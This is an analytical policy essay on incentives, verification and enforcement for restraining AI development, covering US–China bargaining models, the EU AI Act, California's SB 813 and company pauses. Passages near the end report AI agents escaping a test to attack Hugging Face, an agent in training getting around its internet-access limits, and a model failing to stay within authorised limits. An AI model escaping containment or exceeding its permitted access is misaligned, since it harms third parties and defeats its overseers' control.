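Some strategists would rely on threats alone. Each major power would warn that it will sabotage any rival project that comes close to a decisive military advantage, first by hacking and, if necessary, by bombing. In Spaniel's model, such a threat can secure restraint without payment if the threatening state can detect the project in time and the target believes restraint will keep it safe.

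Nobody knows which level of AI capability would give a decisive advantage, so a government could not be sure how far it could go before its rival attacked. A treaty with a numerical cap would at least set a clear limit. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that analysts also disagree widely about how likely a preventive strike on an AI project is.

### Counting and capping AI

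Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed two tests for whether governments can control a dual-use technology. The first is whether outsiders can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones. If they cannot, inspectors need much more access. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's economy and armed forces, because deeper integration exposes more secrets to inspectors. Arms control is most likely to succeed when military uses are easy to distinguish and integration is low.

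Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply these tests to AI. They conclude that AI in general fails both, because the same models have military and civilian uses and will be widely used for each. But they think a superintelligence project would probably pass. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. Superintelligence would also not be part of the economy until someone built it, and governments could keep its training chips apart from those running military AI. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to train such a model across many small sites or with far less computing power.

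There is good reason to doubt their conclusion. Companies already build the largest data centres for commercial AI, so no one can tell from a satellite image whether a data centre's owner is training a better office assistant or a superintelligence. A cap could avoid this problem by covering both. But the cap that Scher and colleagues consider safe would fail the integration test, because it would stop much ordinary commercial development, which is closely tied to the economy. A narrower agreement may pass the test but not be safe enough.

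Counting the chips would also be difficult. On the draft's figures, about 1,600 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ cap in a week. The gap between Epoch AI's high and low estimates of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is more than 800 times that number. Registers and inspections would reduce the uncertainty, but a government would have to be very confident in them before giving up its own projects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) leaves open whether states could verify such limits and would accept the necessary monitoring. It suggests that steering AI's development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities.

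Katzke and Futerman reply that verification need not be perfect, because racing is so dangerous that a state would prefer restraint if its rival also held back. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. But if the lone racer got 12 instead of 2, a state would do better to race whatever it expected its rival to do.

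The argument therefore depends on how governments compare the danger of superintelligence with what they would gain from it. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent would reverse the decision, even without any payment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses another model and reaches a similar conclusion, that a halt can serve a state's own interest if the state thinks losing control would be bad enough. Cooperation in this model becomes easier when the winner's advantage is smaller.

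### Sharing knowledge with a rival

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examine an inducement that consists of knowledge. In their model, a leader and a laggard compete over AI in repeated rounds:

1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. Research may produce a discovery, which brings benefits in every later round. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
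3. The leader decides how much of its knowledge to share with the laggard.
4. Any new discovery may turn out to be the breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains in every later round and the loser loses.

Under the proposed bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

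The laggard gives up its chance of winning, but gains useful technology without paying for research. Both states suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the laggard saves a research cost of 1 per round, and both states avoid an expected 0.25 of accident damage. A discovery is worth 0.9 per round to the leader if the leader doesn't share it, and 0.45 to each state if it does. The leader accepts this loss because it no longer has to worry about the laggard overtaking it.

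The bargain works in this example only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard is likely enough to win that it prefers to race. With a lead of three or more, the leader is safe enough to stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when everyday AI advances are valuable enough that a laggard would always keep researching if left alone. If those advances are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up or accepts a deal.

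Export controls try to keep China further behind. If the Goldilocks effect applies, they could widen the gap until the United States has no reason to offer a deal, even though China still has strong reason to race. Chinese companies seem to value everyday advances enough to keep racing. But the model measures the gap in discoveries, so we cannot use it to judge whether a lead of six or seven months is too small, too large or about right.

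Sharing knowledge can succeed where cash fails because it keeps the laggard able to compete. If the leader pays cash, its lead grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard expects this and starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects the laggard to race, so it may never offer the money. Cash works in some versions of the model, including a few where sharing does not.

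The laggard's ability to compete is also the main risk. In one extension of the model, the laggard can research secretly while still receiving the leader's discoveries. It may overtake the leader this way, and it falls no further behind if its research fails. A leader that expects this will share nothing. Cheating is less tempting if the breakthrough is probably far off, because the laggard would have to pay for years of research. It is also less tempting if accidents are likely, because an accident would reveal the secret work. In either case, the bargain can survive even if the leader cannot monitor the laggard.

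The danger of helping a rival catch up depends on what the leader shares. Training methods would directly help a country build a frontier model, while medical or educational tools might do little. The bargain also places no limit on the leader, which continues towards the breakthrough. A laggard that expected the winner to threaten its survival would be unlikely to accept.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other countries objected that it would permanently divide the world into states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The final text of 1968 therefore promised the states without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear technology. The historian Dane Swango disputes that this was a bargain, because the United States had not committed to helping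 every country that joined, and it also helped some that did not.

The treaty's record also shows the risk of sharing nuclear technology. Some studies cited by Stafford and Trager found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. After India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, most major suppliers began requiring countries to join a nonproliferation agreement before helping them.

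### Benefit sharing and the Montreal Protocol

Benefit sharing means giving states that accept limits on AI development a share of AI products, access to AI or income from it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes it as a way to attract countries that are not at the forefront of AI to an agreement. Leading countries might also favour it to win foreign customers.

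These countries would probably need the smallest payments, because most could not afford to build a frontier model anyway. In the bargaining example, a state needed no payment if its building cost was high enough. Sharing benefits with these countries would mainly secure other help, such as letting inspectors into data centres that foreign companies might use to evade a cap. It would do little to change the plans of the United States or China.

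The review also describes a proposal for an international organisation to certify states that meet safety standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The draft by Scher and colleagues would similarly deny large-scale AI chips to countries outside the agreement while giving members access for permitted uses.

Advocates of combining payment with exclusion often cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. Developing countries got ten extra years to meet the limits, and from 1991 a fund paid their agreed costs of switching to substitutes. China joined that year and India in 1992, after members had agreed to create the fund. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Most developing countries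 faced the trade restrictions and were offered the funding at about the same time, so it is hard to say which did more to persuade them to join.

The Montreal Protocol has limits as a model for AI agreements. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and no country expected refrigerants to give it military dominance. Cheating could also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of a banned chemical and later traced much of it to eastern China, after which emissions fell. A secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace. The protocol is therefore better evidence about how to bring reluctant smaller countries into an agreement than about how to restrain two rivals that each hope to win.

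### Paying a state that expects to win

A state that expects a decisive advantage from AI would demand a very large payment for restraint. In the earlier bargaining example, suppose weapons would give the target 0.95 of the disputed benefit instead of 0.6. With a building cost of 1, the payment it demands rises from 0.49 to 0.84 a year. The payer would still gain slightly by agreeing, but would give away most of what it wanted to protect. A strike that permanently stopped the programme would be better for the payer at any cost below about 5.4, which is more than five years of the entire disputed benefit.

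If each government mainly fears that the other will develop advanced AI first, the most valuable thing either can offer is its own restraint, so money may be the wrong incentive. Katzke and Futerman's argument relies on this exchange of restraint, which needs good verification more than a fund.

A different problem arises if only one country continues developing AI and promises to share the results. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks what the others could do if that country broke its promise. Patell and Guest examine a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They give two reasons to doubt it, and both apply equally to a promise of payment.

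AI would change the balance of power, so a penalty that seems large today might not restrain a government that AI had made much richer and stronger. For example, a country with a $30 trillion economy that deposited $1 trillion as security would risk about 3 per cent of a year's output. If AI made its economy ten times larger, the same deposit would be about 0.3 per cent. Intentions also change, because new leaders take office and existing ones may become more ambitious once they can dominate. A promise to pay another state for restraint therefore faces an extreme form of the commitment problem, since the payer might never again need anything from that state.

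Public promises are a weak guarantee of compliance. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if the United States seemed to benefit. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply. He thinks reputation will matter most if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with those without it, which he considers uncertain.

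A stronger guarantee would make it physically difficult to break the promise. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's large clusters, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Governments could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. These measures would give each side some power to deny AI to the other, but they would also create a serious military weakness, because a rival could use them in an unrelated crisis. They would help only if the other side used them before the leader became strong enough to remove them.

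Patell and Guest are more hopeful about preventing war. Rival governments are unlikely to be sure that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain that advantage, or that it would use it to destroy them. Given these doubts, a modest assurance might dissuade them from attacking. But it is much harder to persuade China to stop building its own data centres than to persuade it not to bomb American ones.

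### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence and a communication channel for AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these measures neither restrain AI development nor include any verification or enforcement, so they are not arms control. It compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce the risk of misunderstanding. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

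Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The understanding extends a 2024 agreement between the two countries that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement after the talks included the new understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how it would work.

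This understanding covers how armed forces use AI but does not limit capability, even if both governments honour it. Both countries remain free to train models of any size and buy as many chips as they can get. An outsider would also struggle to verify compliance, because a weapon that waits for a human order may look exactly like one that does not.

Scher and colleagues had suggested that states work toward a treaty by starting with joint declarations and secure communication channels, and limit training only later. Recent events fit that sequence so far, but they would also fit talks that never lead to anything more. During his November visit to China, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

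## Rules and incentives for AI companies

Any limits on AI that the United States or China accepted would mainly restrict the companies that build it. Unlike with a rival state, a government can enforce contracts with a company in its own courts and send police to close a data centre. Much of the commitment problem therefore disappears, because a government that pays a company for restraint can sue to recover the money if the company breaks the agreement.

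Companies can also resist by lobbying the officials who write the rules, moving work to a more lenient country, or arguing that restraint would only hand the market to a less careful rival. That last argument is self-serving, but it may be true. Governments often want the companies' products, which makes threats to ban them less believable.

### Licences, computing limits and markets

A licensing system lets a regulator stop a model before its release. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asked for something close to this in a June 2026 essay, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). He compared AI models to aircraft and wanted outside experts to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The government would block or reverse the release of models that failed. A company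 may want such rules because they would also bind its rivals. The rules might also protect the position of large developers, which can afford testing more easily than small ones.

A limit on computing power takes effect earlier, at the training stage. Many developers rent their chips, so a government can enforce the limit by ordering data centres to turn customers away. A company can avoid the limit by training abroad, so such limits work better when several governments apply them.

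The European Union relies on access to its market to make AI companies comply with its rules. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order evaluations of general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Under Article 93 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may hold talks with the developer first and accept binding commitments instead.

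A recall would take away a developer's European customers but leave it with the model, the chips and the staff. A recall is therefore closer to an economic sanction than to capability denial, although a company that lost enough income would eventually have to buy fewer chips.

The Commission has so far mostly requested information. In late August its AI Office sent its first formal requests under the Act, to more than 30 companies according to MLex. Some concerned security and outside testing, and others training data and copyright. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate.

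By then the Commission had a serious case to examine. In July, some 700 AI agents from OpenAI had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic had reported similar incidents. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. On 4 December Newpost.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026) relayed a report that the Commission planned to open proceedings against them that month. As far as was publicly known, the Commission had still not restricted any model and had used its recall power only as a threat.

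The threat to exclude a company from the EU is weaker when officials are also asking it to offer its models there. *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (Landauro, 2026) reported that Anthropic was not yet offering its cyber security models in the EU in April 2026. The next month, Commission officials planned to ask the company to make Mythos, one of its most capable models, available there, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

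The law's reach is also in dispute, because the agents escaped during testing and some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. If they are right, the Commission has little power over testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

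Detection may be the biggest weakness. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists in Lisbon that the European Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their AI agents are doing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study that judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise AI models by 2030.

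### The trade-off between joining and obeying

A regulator has to persuade developers to join its scheme and then to obey it, and a penalty that helps with the second can hurt the first. A simple model shows why. A developer can join and obey, join and secretly cheat, or stay out. In the EU's case, staying out means not selling there. The payoffs are:

- Obey: V − C − qF
- Cheat: V + G − H − pF
- Stay out: 0

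V is the value of joining, such as access to customers, and C is the cost of following the rules. G is the extra gain from cheating, and H is the cost of hiding it. F is the loss from a penalty. A cheating developer is penalized with probability p, and an honest one is wrongly penalized with probability q.

As long as cheaters are more likely to be punished than honest developers, obeying beats cheating if the penalty F is greater than (C + G − H)/(p − q). Obeying beats staying out if F is less than (V − C)/q, so the penalty has to fall between these two limits.

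As an invented example, suppose that joining is worth $480 million, following the rules costs $200 million, cheating brings in another $350 million, and hiding the cheating costs $100 million. Suppose also that the regulator punishes half of all cheats and, by mistake, 6 per cent of honest developers.

| Case | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Largest penalty an honest developer will risk |
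|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $1.02 billion | $4.67 billion |
| Regulator punishes 75% of cheats | $0.65 billion | $4.67 billion |
| Regulator punishes 25% of cheats | $2.37 billion | $4.67 billion |
| Mistaken penalties fall to 3% | $0.96 billion | $9.33 billion |
| Value of joining falls to $240 million | $1.02 billion | $0.67 billion |

Better detection lowers the fine needed to deter cheating, and it does not make honest developers less willing to join. A larger fine also deters cheating, but it costs honest developers more when the regulator fines them by mistake. Without such mistakes, larger fines would not discourage them from joining. If the regulator caught fewer than about 16 per cent of cheats, no fine could both deter cheating and keep honest developers willing to join.

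No penalty works in the last row. In the model, the value of joining rises with the share of advanced AI development that the scheme covers and can verify. The $240 million is the value of joining when that share falls from 60 to 30 per cent. This is a version of the companies' complaint about competition, because a developer gains less from accepting limits if most of its rivals have not accepted them.

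Under the EU's cap on fines, a company with a turnover of $30 billion could be fined at most $900 million, which is too little to deter cheating at the starting values. The threat of losing the European market could make up the difference, if the company believed it.

That suggests the regulator could avoid the trade-off by withdrawing all the benefits of joining from any developer it finds cheating, instead of charging a fine. At the starting detection rates, benefits worth more than $1.02 billion would be enough to deter cheating. They would also attract developers, since an honest one could expect to keep them 94 per cent of the time. The same benefits would then serve as both inducement and punishment, as American support did for the states in Miller's study that depended on it.

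The model covers one developer making one decision, and it treats every breach as deliberate. But as Virkkunen's remark suggests, a company that means to obey may still be penalized for what its agents did without its knowledge, which would give it a reason to stay out. Unlike a penalty for something that never happened, this one would also give the company a reason to control its agents better.

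### Benefits in return for care

Governments can reward companies for restraint with benefits such as supply contracts and subsidised computing. A contract to supply government departments can require safety tests and end if the company fails them. The contract's influence depends on how much of the company's income it provides. Subsidised computing shares a drawback with civil nuclear cooperation, because chips granted as a reward for restraint could be used to build a stronger model. The government could require the company to use them only for safety research, but that would free more of the company's own chips for other work.

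Permission to coordinate might be the cheapest benefit a government could offer companies in return for restraint. Companies that agree to delay their products risk breaking competition law. Suppose a pause would save a developer $10 million in expected accident costs, but would cost it $30 million in lost customers if it paused alone and $5 million if its rivals paused too. The developer would need a payment of at least $20 million to pause alone, but it would gain from a joint pause without any payment. The government would still need to check that no company was secretly training models or using the agreement to raise prices.

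Protection from lawsuits came closest to becoming law in California's SB 813. The March 2025 draft let private organisations approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a developer whose model was certified at the time of an injury would have had a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The analysis objected that a developer who cannot be sued has less reason to be careful, and that injured people would have to bear the loss. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

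The May 2025 version of SB 813 was weaker. A court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but the injured person could try to prove otherwise, as the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains.

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither protection. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Developers do not have to hire an auditor, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make anyone liable. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the requirements for approved auditors. Developers may pay their auditors, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

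The change removes most of the financial reason to take part. Suppose a developer expects to lose $100 million in lawsuits, and certification would cost $30 million in fees and delays. A complete defence might save nearly the whole $100 million. A presumption that defeated half the claims would save $50 million, still more than certification costs. If an audit is merely useful evidence and cuts the losses by a tenth, it saves $10 million, which is less than certification costs. Some developers may still seek certification to reassure customers or insurers. SB 813 provides no evidence on whether legal protection makes developers more careful, because California never offered that protection.

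### Pauses and promises without a regulator

AI developers' conduct gives some evidence of what they will do when nobody pays or orders them to show restraint. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. The company had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

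No government had paid for the old promise or threatened Anthropic over it. The change looks like an understandable internal judgement about competition. But only one company at a time can be well ahead of all the others, so if two evenly matched developers both adopted this policy, neither would pause, however dangerous their models became.

OpenAI has paused work on its models several times. After the attack on Hugging Face, it suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then announced a much broader halt to work with its most capable models.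 Reuters later relayed a report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Payment does not explain this restraint, and no regulator is known to have ordered it. The timing suggests that OpenAI was reacting to its own incidents, but those incidents also exposed it to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it is hard to tell how far it acted on its own judgement and how far from fear of punishment. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of internal judgement, because the company gave up a product over test results. But OpenAI kept the model and its chips, and it alone decides when to resume.

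Anthropic has since slowed down too, despite its February change. In December 2026 the Russian outlet Nakanune.ru reported that the company had introduced a 14-day wait before using new models and delayed training its next one by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Amodei was also proposing a pause of 60 to 90 days after each new model finished training. That would use up between 30 and 45 per cent of the American lead of six and a half months if Chinese developers did not pause too. Shorter delays use up less of the lead, and a company can take them without its competitors doing the same.

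President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord names no common auditor or testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

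The accord offers the companies no payment and sets no penalty. They may have signed to avoid stricter laws, in which case they were responding to a distant threat, since the government may later turn the accord into law. They may also have thought the procedures sensible, and developers already did much of the testing themselves. They gave up little by signing, because the accord sets no limit on what they may build. The accord would become better evidence of restraint if a company held back a profitable model because its outside evaluator objected.
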